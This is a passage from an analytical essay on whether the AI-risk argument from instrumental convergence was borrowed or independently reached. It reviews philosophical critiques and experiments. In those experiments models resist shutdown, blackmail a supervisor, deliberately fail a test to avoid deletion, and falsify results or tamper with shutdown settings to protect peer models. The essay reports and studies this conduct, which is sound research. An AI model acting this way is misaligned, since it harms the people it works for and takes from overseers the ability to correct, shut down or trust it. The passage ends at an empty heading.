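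The theorem supports the claim about survival more directly than the claim about control. Turner and colleagues also expected patient agents to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but this too was a conjecture. Their mathematics is therefore closer to Russell's conclusion than to Hinton's, although Russell's robot has a specific goal rather than a random one.

### What the count leaves out

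The three-quarters figure depends on how finely the world is divided into states. Thorstad imagines replacing the single off state with "Dreamland", a network of states that a machine can enter but never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has nine states and staying outside still leads to three, then by the same count, entering Dreamland is best for three quarters of goals.

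Thorstad thinks this presents defenders of the theorem with a dilemma. If machines would prefer Dreamland, designers could make them safe by providing it. If a clever machine would instead realise that counting sheep is much the same as being off, the number of states is not a good guide to its behaviour.

The second answer is more plausible. The coffee robot delivers no coffee from any of Dreamland's nine states, so it has the same reason to avoid all of them. But that reason depends on the robot's goal, and the theorem was supposed to work without knowing the goal. Dreamland is therefore a problem for all three men's claim that almost any goal leads a machine to seek survival or control. It doesn't undermine the coffee robot example, because Russell specified the goal and reasoned from it.

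Thorstad also doubts that shuffling a machine's rewards reveals much about the machine. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Most shuffles of his values would favour a crime against her, since there are many he could commit, but that doesn't make him likely to commit one, because his values didn't come from a shuffle. The values of a machine that people have designed and trained won't come from one either.

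He makes a similar objection to Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, which divides the universe into regions. The machine can use up material in one region to get the energy to restore material in another. If a unit of material is worth 1 to the machine where humans live and 3 elsewhere, the machine gains 2 from each unit it moves out of the human region. If designers reverse these values, it gains by moving material to where humans live. LeCun made much the same point in 2019 when he denied that sensible designers would choose a dangerous objective.

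Designers don't control a machine's goals as directly as this suggests. Thorstad discusses an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys, which learned to value the keys as well. In places with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. He replies that this was a very simple system, and that one trained on text from nearly all areas of human knowledge is unlikely to go so badly wrong. To illustrate this, he asked GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, as in an example of Russell's. Its answer was no, with moral reasons.

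That is weak evidence, because the reply shows only that GPT-4o can recognise the right answer. Hinton worries about machines that understand what people want and pursue something else. In Bengio's account of reward seizure, a machine planning to take control would give the same reply. Thorstad makes a stronger point when he says that the burden of proof lies with those who predict catastrophe. It is easy to show that goals sometimes go wrong, but the third claim on his list requires them to go so wrong that the machine would accept humanity's disempowerment in pursuing them.

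### What follows if we know nothing about the goal

Gaining options isn't always the same as staying safe. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. In a single choice between two actions, she is equally likely to prefer either. He finds only three biases. Sia is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, actions that preserve her current desires, and actions that allow more choices later.

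The bias towards later choices is close to Turner's result. If Sia can take one prize today or wait and choose from three others, waiting is best three times out of four. But Gallow shows that this bias can put her life at risk. Suppose she can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. Each time she survives, she faces the same choice again. Most of her plans begin with roulette, so if she picks a plan and sticks to it, she is much more likely to play than to take the safe option.

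This strange result comes partly from how Gallow randomly samples Sia's desires: how much she likes one possible course of events is independent of how much she likes any other. Ordinary goals connect these preferences. A robot that wants people to have coffee prefers every course of events in which they get it, and its own destruction makes most of those less likely. Gallow's model therefore shows how little follows from complete ignorance about an agent's desires, but it doesn't show that a machine with a recognisable goal would be careless about its survival.

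Gallow's other objection, which doesn't depend on random desires, is that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Likewise, if Sia's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources or make herself cleverer would only delay her. Gallow thinks people hide this problem when they say that a machine "will be incentivised" to gain something. They may mean that having it would be useful, or that pursuing it would be rational given what it would take to get it.

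Hinton's argument is the most vulnerable to this objection, because he doesn't discuss what a machine would have to give up to gain control. Russell at least compares two courses of action in his decision problem, though he leaves out most of the drawbacks. Bengio and his co-authors consider when an attempt to take control would be worth the risk, and they expect a weak machine to wait.

Gallow adds that "more likely" doesn't mean "likely". People asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't choose either. This is a fair point when there are many possible actions, but it is less reassuring when there are only two, such as accepting or resisting shutdown.

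### More resources than what?

Philosophers often say that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but they disagree about what to compare it with. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Nathaniel Sharadin gives the example of Artie, who will get a job if he writes to either the head of the department or the dean. If he didn't write to the head, he would write to the dean, so writing to the head makes him no more likely to get the job than not doing so, even though it guarantees success. Sharadin's solution is to always name the alternative. Writing to the head promotes Artie's goal compared with writing to the university's president, who would turn him down, but not compared with writing to the dean.

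Sharadin then applies this to resources. Acquiring an extreme amount is better than acquiring none for almost any goal, but machines will seldom have only those two options. The comparison that matters for danger is between an extreme amount and a moderate one, and for many goals the extra makes no difference. Someone who wants a stick of gum is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million.

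One possible reply uses Bostrom's example of a machine that keeps rechecking its 32 paperclips. If the machine cared about nothing else, even a tiny gain in certainty would be worth pursuing. But Sharadin thinks reasons of this kind are probably very weak, so a modest drawback or a little concern for people would outweigh them.

His objection applies mainly to the pursuit of control, and so to Hinton, who says that more control is useful but doesn't say how much more or compared with what. It doesn't apply to survival, because a machine is either on or off. Staying on helps with almost any unfinished goal, and it is dangerous when people are trying to turn the machine off. Russell also specifies the alternative, since the robot in his example disables the human rather than leaving her alone.

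Bengio connects the two goals by pointing out that control makes survival more secure. This explains why even a machine with a small task might seek a great deal of power. But the reason is strong only if the machine expects serious opposition and has no easier way to avoid it, such as doing its job well.

### Must a rational agent keep its goals?

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, question a different item on Bostrom's list, goal preservation. They argue that an agent that gives up its goal never fails to take the means to a goal it has, because it does whatever the goal requires until the change and no longer has the goal afterward.

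In one of the paper's examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. If she paints all day without pressing it, she will stop painting on the second day, but by then she will no longer want a blue wall. So according to the paper, she will not have been irrational on either day.

A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the paper replied that she is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because at that moment she still wants the wall to be blue and knows it won't be unless she presses. Southan answered that the paper's claim is narrower than it sounds. He agrees that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, but denies that rationality requires the agent to keep it. He also doesn't predict that machines will abandon their goals.

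How a machine evaluates the future matters more for predicting its behaviour than whether we call it rational. A machine that evaluates all future days by its current goal will press the button, but one that evaluates each day by the goal it will have that day may not. Another participant noted that the second kind of machine would have an incentive to give itself very easy goals. The objective-driven planners that worry Russell are of the first kind, so the critic is right about them.

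The timing problem does little to weaken any of the three men's main arguments, because survival and control can be useful whether or not rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. It matters more for Hinton's proposed solution, since he hopes that machines with maternal instincts would choose to keep those instincts. Gallow's work gives him some support. In the simplest case, Sia can keep her desires and then choose between two prizes, or change them so that she is certain to take the first. Two of the three possible results require her to keep her desires, so keeping them is best two times out of three. Gallow considers desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list.

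### When power is within reach

Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends a limited version of the argument against objections from Gallow and Thorstad. He says an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities of outcomes. A machine that stays on could usually produce the same result as being off by doing nothing, so survival gives it every possibility that shutdown would, and normally others too.

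Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose a position that adds to its possibilities in this way. He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and isn't indifferent to everything, and that no outcome is favoured in advance and no goal ruled out. His result differs from Gallow's partly because his agents care only about final outcomes, whereas Gallow's agent, Sia, may also care about how she reaches them.

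Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so it may be impossible to say which option gives more power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, a machine can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 50%, leaving each of the others at about 17%. The table shows the expected results for two machines.

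| Machine's goal | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the one bad outcome (0) among three good ones (1) | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Reach the one good outcome (1) among three bad ones (0) | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The first machine should prefer the first position, and the second machine should prefer the second. Tarsney uses cases like this to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of agents whose goals are unknown.

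Near-absolute power is an exception. An agent with such power can get almost anything it might want with near certainty, so an agent without it may take large risks to gain it. As with Bengio's reward-seeking machine, the better the agent's prospects already are, the higher its chance of success must be before an attempt is worthwhile.

Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence may predict little in a world where many agents hold each other in check, but more if some machine has a good chance of dominating the rest. This fits Bengio's version best, because he expects deals between people and machines to last only while neither side can be sure of winning. Hinton is also thinking of machines much cleverer than people, but he states his claim about control more broadly. Tarsney's work supports that claim less for an ordinary assistant surrounded by others of similar ability.

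Even a machine that seeks power might not take it from people. Tarsney imagines friends ordering pizza who are so deferential that any one of them could choose the toppings, so each has complete power over the order without reducing anyone else's. He suspects that power becomes at least partly competitive once agents want different things and won't give way. He doesn't claim that real machines will have random goals, but he notes that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about.

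### A shared gap as evidence of borrowing

Russell, Hinton and Bengio all leave a gap between an agent having some reason to seek survival or control and the agent actually seeking it. On the standard model of a rational agent, a reason leads to action unless something outweighs it, so closing the gap requires knowing how often that happens. None of the three gives a general answer, and the theorems don't provide one either.

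Bostrom's thesis has the same gap. Only the word "implying" connects the usefulness of certain means to the prediction that many agents are likely to pursue them. Gallow and Thorstad both object to that inference. A reader could have adopted the inference from Bostrom without noticing that it needed defending.

But people who had never read Bostrom left the same gap. Asimov's Susan Calvin concluded that the Machines were protecting themselves just because they had a reason to. We naturally expect people to go after whatever would be useful to them, and we expect the same of machines. Suppose that 90% of authors who borrowed the argument would leave this gap, and 80% of those who worked it out alone. If we had put the chance that an author borrowed it at 50%, finding the gap should then raise that chance only to 53%.

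The weaknesses that the three versions don't share don't settle whether the idea was borrowed either. Russell needs to show that designers will keep giving machines fixed goals, Hinton that the benefits of control usually outweigh the drawbacks, and Bengio that training will produce the goals he fears. These differences suggest that each man adapted the argument to the kind of machine he had in mind, which he could have done whether or not he first heard it from someone else. We can't learn much from the exceptions they omit, either. Russell knew Bostrom's work and still left most of its exceptions out of his talks, so Hinton's not mentioning them in interviews doesn't show that he had never come across them.

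## Is self-preserving behaviour in AI models independent evidence?

Since 2025 Hinton and Bengio have cited experiments as well as reasoning. In these experiments, AI models stall, lie or threaten people to avoid shutdown. If models do this for the reason Omohundro and Bostrom gave, it matters much less who learned the argument from whom, because the models' behaviour doesn't depend on how Hinton came to predict it.

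Self-preserving behaviour in AI models may, however, depend on what people have written. AI companies train language models on text that includes discussions of instrumental convergence and many stories about machines that fight to survive. A model that resists shutdown may be reasoning from its goal, or it may be imitating the machines in those stories. Bengio and colleagues accept that a model could copy the human urge to survive without anyone intending it.

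### Blackmail and an interrupted maths test

The best-known experiment is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), in which Aengus Lynch and colleagues put 16 models in charge of email at fictional companies. In the main scenario, as Thorstad describes it in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the model can infer from the emails that a supervisor plans to shut it down at 5 p.m. and is having an affair. Claude 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Salib's *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (2025) reports that essentially every model Anthropic tested was willing to attempt blackmail.

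Lynch and colleagues also varied the scenario. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that in their tests the threat of replacement alone led models to do harmful things, as did a conflict between the model's goal and the company's new direction. Only the conflict clearly fits the instrumental argument. If a replacement would pursue the same goal equally well, the original has no instrumental reason to resist, as Yudkowsky pointed out in 2001.

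Thorstad describes a simpler test, with no story about a villain or an affair, run by Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues asked 13 models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that requesting the next problem would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

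An instruction to allow shutdown cut resistance to 2% in o3 and 0% in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. When the researchers said that this instruction took priority over any other, Grok 4's rate fell to 2%. Thorstad considers these results weak evidence for a catastrophe, since they come from a single harmless task and the persistent resistance came largely from one model. But a harmless task is enough to test whether a goal leads a model to resist shutdown.

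### What each explanation predicts

Researchers have proposed four explanations for self-preserving behaviour in AI models. The model may reason that it can't finish its task if it is shut down. Its instructions may be unclear, and it may misjudge which one matters more. It may treat the situation as a story and play the part of a rebellious machine. Or it may have learned a habit of self-preservation from its training text, without treating the situation as fiction.

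The table groups role-play and imitation because both depend on training text. It shows roughly how resistance should change under each explanation when researchers change the test.

| Change to the test | Reasoning from a goal | Unclear instructions | Role-play or imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown comes after the task is finished | Less | Less | Little change |
| Instructions clearly put shutdown first | Less, if the model's goal includes obeying them | Less | Little change |
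| Breaking a clear rule becomes the only way to finish the task | More | Little change | Little change |
| The threat to the model is more dramatic, but the task is unaffected | Little change | Little change | More |
| The training text has fewer self-preserving machines | Little change | Little change | Less |

No single row is decisive, because a good imitation of a calculating machine would also respond to what is useful.

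### Unclear instructions

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* (2025) describes a reanalysis of the Palisade result. The company's interpretability team built a similar test and ran it mainly on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used a stricter measure, under which a model that did anything except proceed immediately to the shutdown had failed to comply. Each version ran 1,000 times:

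- With the original instructions, the model complied 7% of the time.
- With a warning that a shutdown might come and that it must comply, 84%.
- With a clear statement that shutdown took priority over the maths, 100%.
- With the same statement and the news that a newer model would replace it after a complete wipe, still 100%.
- With the original instructions and the shutdown moved to after the maths, 100%.

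The clear instructions also worked every time on o3 and o4-mini. The DeepMind team concluded that the resistance came from ambiguous instructions, not a "survival drive". But Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that Palisade's researchers thought ambiguity and survival behaviour "can't be the whole explanation". The DeepMind team also tried Palisade's clarified instructions and found that they worked less well than its own.

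The results count against the idea that the models fear being wiped, since such a fear should have made at least some difference. The instrumental argument, however, predicts this pattern. A model that has finished its maths has no further reason to stay on, just as LeCun's coffee robot has none once it has delivered the coffee. If a model's main goal is to follow instructions, and those instructions put shutdown first, shutting down serves that goal.

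Readers of the post raised this objection. One commenter argued that the model had followed the logic of instrumental convergence but gave more weight to explicit instructions. One of the researchers replied that he thought the results fitted the narrow claim that a model resists because shutdown would interrupt its current task, but gave no evidence for the general claim that training has made it preserve itself whenever it has the choice. The commenter answered that there was no separate general kind of self-preservation, since a model that applied the same reasoning to more tasks would resist more widely. The commenter is right that Bostrom's thesis requires only that, but a test with one maths task can't show that a model resists shutdown across many goals.

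In ordinary work, a model may also doubt that a request to stop is genuine. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into records of coding work and gave models a way to check who had sent them. They ran 63,000 tests on seven models. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of coding tasks, 3.6% on another, and 1.4% in sessions recorded from real developers. Most models complied less often when they could not check the sender. On one set of tasks, non-compliance by Anthropic's Fable 5 rose from 0% to 23%.

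Doubts about the sender don't explain every refusal. In the developers' sessions, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had checked the request and found it genuine. In about a quarter, the model gave the task's importance as its reason for continuing. In one case, Kimi K3 confirmed the request but postponed shutdown because its fix was "complete and unsubmitted". That reason is about finishing the task, and self-preservation wasn't among the main reasons that Biyani and colleagues recorded.

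### When breaking a rule is useful

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested more directly whether usefulness makes the difference. They gave ten models seven office-like jobs, such as saving work before a computer shuts down or keeping a service running on a tight budget. Each job had an approved procedure and a tempting shortcut, such as interfering with the shutdown controls or taking another team's credits. They ran eight versions of each job three times on each model, for 1,680 runs in all.

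The models took the shortcut in only 5.1% of runs. Two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of the cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took it. Comparing the versions is more informative than the overall rate:

| Comparison | Change in how often models took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Approved procedure blocked, compared with open | +15.7 points |
| Shortcut allowed but useless, compared with allowed and useful | −7.6 points |
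| Success described as critical, compared with ordinary | 0.0 points |
| Existential language added to critical stakes | −0.5 points |

When breaking the rules was the only way to finish the job, models did so in 37 of 210 runs, up from 4 in 210. More dramatic language had no such effect. We would expect these results if models break the rules to get the job done, but they are hard to explain if models do it because dramatic prompts remind them of films. In most cases with a clear record, the model tried the approved procedure first.

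Even so, the 37 runs are a minority. When the approved procedure failed on the budget job, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the work unfinished. Several of the shortcuts also involve money or computing time, so the results concern instrumental rule-breaking in general more than survival. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say that their results don't confirm the instrumental convergence thesis, because a useful action may have another cause.

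Fortune (2026) reported in April that self-preserving sabotage dropped to almost nothing when another Google DeepMind team removed prompt language that stressed the goal. Companies hardly ever use such language in practice. The result fits the instrumental argument, because a more important goal gives a model a stronger reason to avoid being shut down. It also fits role-play, because a prompt about pursuing a goal at all costs closely resembles a description of a film villain.

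### Protecting the job, itself or somebody else

Zhang and colleagues tried to separate models that protect their work from models that protect themselves. In their study, a simulated person asks an AI agent to make a decision about itself, such as handing its work to a replacement or reporting its own mistakes. They ran 142 scenarios on 15 models, producing 6,944 conversations. The agents showed some self-preservation in 26.4% of the conversations, ranging from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These rates include mild protests followed by obedience, and the researchers wrote many of the scenarios to push agents towards self-preservation, so the rates don't measure how often it happens in normal use.

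When agents showed self-preservation, they cited their own fate as the reason in 37% of cases, the task in 30% and other people in 19%. Different changes affected the two most common reasons. When the agent faced restrictions instead of permanent deletion, cases that cited its own fate fell from 10% to 3% of conversations, while cases that cited the task stayed at 12%. Making the work less likely to fail without the agent roughly halved the cases that cited the task and left the others unchanged.

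The task cases fit the instrumental argument, since an agent that nobody needs for the job has less reason to stay on. The cases about the agent's own fate are harder to explain this way. In one pair of scenarios, an agent taking a short knowledge test deliberately gave wrong answers in 5% of conversations when the score had no consequences, and in 24% when a high score would lead to its replacement and deletion. An agent whose final goal was to do well on the test would have answered correctly. To explain the wrong answers, we have to suppose that the agent had some other goal, which might be long-term usefulness or survival for its own sake.

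In other scenarios, behaviour that looks like self-preservation protects somebody else. An agent asked to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted 10% of the time, but 54% of the time when that memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. Without the comparison, someone could easily have mistaken concern for the clinic's patients for self-preservation.

Models also protect each other. Potter, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, tested eight models on tasks that would lead to another model's shutdown. The models falsified results, tampered with shutdown settings and tried to copy the other model to safety, although nobody had asked them to protect it. Some rates reached 99% when the other model had cooperated in the past. Protecting it went against the goal people had given them, so the usual instrumental argument doesn't explain it.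 In a second article, Fortune (2026) quotes the researchers' suggestion that models may copy human loyalty or have "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents". If models can learn to protect others by imitating people, they could learn to protect themselves the same way.

Models can just as easily copy human self-interest. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) showed models the same performance figures twice, once with the model as the system that people might replace and once with it as the proposed replacement. Many models argued for whichever system they were, and invented drawbacks of switching only when they were the existing system. The bias was strongest when the newer system was less than two percentage points better. A planner that wanted to avoid being replaced might argue this way,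 but so do employees whose jobs are at risk, and models have learned from many of their arguments.

### Playing a part

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review from October 2026, points out that Anthropic's blackmail scenario gave the model no way to preserve its goal except harmful action. The review concludes that Anthropic's study and an earlier one can't distinguish instrumental self-preservation from simpler behaviour that the scenario triggers, and that role-play remains a possible explanation.

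Lynch and colleagues compared runs in which Claude Opus 4's output described the threat as genuine with runs in which it described the situation as a test. The model resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the first group and 6.5% of the second. This difference doesn't rule out play-acting, because the researchers didn't assign the runs to the two groups at random. A model that suspects a test may behave well because it expects to be graded, and a model absorbed in a story may call the story real.

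When Zhang and colleagues told agents that they were being evaluated, the rate of self-preservation fell only from 68% to 60%. Two of the three models whose reasoning they could read described almost every conversation as a test but still showed self-preservation. So the belief that a situation is real can't be the main cause. Role-play still could be, because an actor can play a part while knowing that the scene isn't real.

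### What happens when the training text changes

The most direct way to test imitation is to change what a model learns from. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained four language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. One learned from ordinary web text. Another learned from the same text with most writing about AI removed, including stories about characters such as HAL 9000. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus invented documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's documents showed AI systems behaving badly, and the other's showed them behaving well.

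They then gave each model thousands of situations with two possible actions. The bad action, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources, was always one that would help with many different goals. The invented documents covered some of these situations but not others.

| Training text | Bad choices, situations in the invented documents | Bad choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
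| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The researchers controlled the text, so these differences are good evidence that writing about AI affects how a model says an AI would act. Stories of good behaviour had by far the largest effect. Stories of bad behaviour made a difference only in the situations they described, perhaps because ordinary text already contains plenty of such stories.

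The 31% that remained after filtering does not necessarily come from reasoning. A model choosing at random would score 50%, so these small models may have been unsure. The filtered text also still described many people who wanted to live and to gain power. The test shows that text about AI has an effect, but it does not show how a more capable agent would behave without that text.

In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues studied Anthropic's own blackmail result. They considered whether later training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in Claude 4's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations and had very few examples of an AI using tools on its own. In their account, when the model met an unfamiliar situation, it fell back on what it had learned about how an AI behaves from the text it was first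 trained on. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

Two findings support this account. Claude misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if it were following expectations about AI characters in general. The researchers also trained a model on documents about the values they wanted it to have and stories about admirable AI systems. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

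This doesn't prove that science fiction caused the blackmail, because a remedy can work without reversing the original cause. The good stories may have replaced a bad example, or they may have taught the model a moral reason strong enough to outweigh its instrumental one. Another of the team's results suggests that reasons matter. Training on examples in which an AI turned down a chance to misbehave reduced bad behaviour from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons, it fell to about 3%.

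The model's own explanations don't settle the question either. Kutasov and colleagues quote a typical passage in which a model chooses blackmail because "my decommissioning would end my ability" to serve its goal. This is almost exactly Omohundro's step from a final goal to self-preservation. But his argument has been online since 2007, and a model could produce the sentence because it learned the argument, because it worked it out itself, or because it is justifying something it would have done anyway.

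Training text can be enough to produce self-preserving behaviour, without the model needing to work out that survival would help it. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained on short answers that treat the model's own continuation as valuable. When tested in 36 longer conversations about new situations, these models also argued against shutdown. The effect was strongest when the training answers gave the model a personal stake in continuing.

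### Does a machine have to fear death?

The instrumental argument doesn't depend on machines feeling fear, so LeCun and Zador's point that machines never evolved a survival instinct doesn't refute it. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, gives the same reply about the experiments, and says the behaviour arises because systems that have tools and are aware of their situation pursue goals.

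However, the reply also means that a model that behaves as if it were afraid in an experiment is not evidence for the argument. The sceptics' point that AI didn't evolve is also less reassuring for language models, because they are trained on text written by people who did, and a model can reproduce the behaviour of frightened people whether or not it feels anything. If a model blackmails its supervisor, the damage is the same whether it was imitating HAL or had planned the blackmail.

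### What would count as independent evidence

The experiments give good evidence that AI agents sometimes resist shutdown, and reasonable evidence that they sometimes do so to finish a job. The best support for the instrumental explanation is that models break rules more often when doing so is useful and stop resisting when the task is over. Tests in which models protect each other, or fail an exam to avoid deletion, fit imitation better. All the models in these tests learned from human writing, so the results don't show that machines with very different final goals would come to self-preservation on their own. This makes the evidence weak as confirmation independent of the people who made the argument.

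Researchers could reduce the influence of modern stories by testing a model trained only on old text. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes Talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters that learned from books, newspapers, patents and other English text from before 1930. The Decoder reports that such models could help show which traits all language models share and which come from a particular collection of text. Nobody appears to have published a shutdown test on Talkie. If it resisted shutdown, Asimov, HAL and Bostrom could not be the reason. But it could still have learned the behaviour from older writing by people who feared death, or from *Erewhon* and *Leviathan*, which are old enough to be in its training text.

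A cleaner test would use agents trained only by acting in a simulated world, never on human text. Researchers would give them many different final goals and let them learn how the world works, including what an off switch does. They would have to keep the switch from affecting the agents during training, because an agent that lost reward whenever somebody switched it off could learn to avoid the switch by habit. If the instrumental argument is right, the agents would then resist being switched off when that would hurt their goal, ignore the switch when it made no difference, and press it themselves when being off would help.

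Suppose we think the argument is equally likely to be right or wrong about such agents, and that this pattern has a 60% chance of appearing if the argument is right and a 10% chance if it is wrong. Seeing the pattern would raise our probability that the argument is right from 50% to 86%, and not seeing it would lower that probability to 31%. Seeing another language model threaten its supervisor would change the probability far less, because we would expect that from imitation too.

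## Did meetings, books and funding spread the argument?

Between 2009 and 2017, a bestselling book and several conferences presented instrumental convergence to mainstream AI researchers. Donors worried about human extinction paid for two of the conferences and later funded some of the people who attended. Public records list who took part, who signed and who received money, so we can check whether Russell, Hinton and Bengio made the argument before or after each event.

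### A sceptical panel in 2009

Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who in 2008 was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional body, set up a panel on AI's long-term future. Horvitz had been friendly with I. J. Good, and told Khatchadourian that even if ideas like Good's intelligence explosion were crazy or improbable, it would be useful to find out whether researchers could prevent a bad outcome. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 panel members and names 19 people photographed at their February 2009 meeting in Asilomar, California. Neither list includes Russell, Hinton, Bengio, Omohundro, Bostrom or Yudkowsky.

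The AAAI panel probably did little to spread the argument. Its interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), describes "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. Members suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were. The report discusses Asimov's laws but not the idea that an ordinary goal could lead a machine to protect itself.

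### Bostrom's bestseller

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) repeated the instrumental goals from his 2012 paper and reached far more readers. Elon Musk and Bill Gates recommended the book. Khatchadourian wrote that Bostrom had brought the rigour of analytic philosophy to ideas that "emerged at the margins of academic thought".

The book can't have introduced Russell to the argument, because his textbook had reported it five years earlier. The book is a likelier source for Hinton, who talked with Bostrom in London the year after it was published, but no known record shows that Hinton read it.

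Many AI researchers knew of the book's argument and rejected it. Oren Etzioni, who had served on the 2009 panel and had once replied to a talk by Bostrom, called the fear of intelligent machines a "Frankenstein complex". He conceded that the field would have to face Bostrom's questions one day.

### The Puerto Rico meeting and the open letter

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a private conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico. CRASSH, a research centre in Cambridge, reported that Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, paid for it. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists Russell as an organiser and a speaker. Bostrom spoke in a session on the intelligence explosion, and Yudkowsky was on the panel that followed. Neither the programme nor the caption of the group photograph names Hinton, Bengio or LeCun, though the photograph includes Hinton's former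 student Ilya Sutskever.

At least five members of the sceptical 2009 panel attended. Bart Selman, one of the panel's chairs, said in the slides *Intelligence Explosion* that warnings in 2009 came from outside AI and seemed "over-hyped". Five years later, he said, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception was finally starting to work. If Selman is right, technical progress did more than any book or donor to make researchers listen.

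Soon after the meeting, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), whose signatories include Russell, Hinton, Bengio and LeCun as well as Omohundro, Bostrom and Yudkowsky. The letter calls for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" but doesn't mention superintelligence or self-preservation, so a signature doesn't show that the signatory accepted the argument.

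The longer document that came with the letter does make the argument, however. Russell wrote it with the physicist Max Tegmark, the institute's president, and Daniel Dewey, a researcher at Bostrom's institute. The published version, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), explains that a system choosing the best actions for a task has "a natural subgoal" of avoiding anything that would stop it from continuing, such as being switched off or given a different job. It describes acquiring resources as another natural subgoal and cites Omohundro's 2007 Summit talk and Bostrom's 2012 paper for both.

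In 2015 Hinton signed a letter whose accompanying document contained the argument he would make in public eight years later, including the word "subgoal". Bengio signed it too, four years before he reviewed Russell's book. The signatures are weak evidence that either man took the argument from the document, since people often sign letters without reading the attachments, and "subgoal" is a common word in AI. But both could easily have read the argument in this document, which was by a leading computer scientist, without visiting a rationalist website.

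The document also points to an older idea from AI research. In 1995 Kristian Hammond and colleagues used the word "stabilization" for cases in which an agent's own actions make its surroundings suit it better over time, as when a cook always puts the knives back in the same drawer. Hammond's team had named something close to seeking control twelve years before Omohundro's talk. This precedent makes it more believable that an AI researcher could have found the argument unaided, though none of the three men is known to have started from Hammond's work.

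### Bengio and Russell at Asilomar

The institute held a second conference in January 2017, this time at Asilomar. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists both Bengio and Russell as speakers on the opening morning. Russell's slides included the coffee line. Bengio therefore probably heard the argument from Russell more than two years before the Facebook debate, the first firm evidence that he knew it. Omohundro, Bostrom and Yudkowsky are in the group photograph with Bengio. LeCun also attended and remained unpersuaded. Hinton is not in the programme, the photograph or the list of participants missing from the photograph.

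In an online discussion, *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research*, one commenter recalled that Bengio had been dismissive three years earlier and wrote that the conference "seems to have changed his mind". Another gave much of the credit to his student David Krueger, who ran AI safety meetups at Bengio's institute. These remarks are hearsay, and Bengio says he didn't take the danger to heart until 2023. Both accounts could be true if he became interested enough in 2017 to do some safety research but still thought the danger was far away.

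### Who received money, and when

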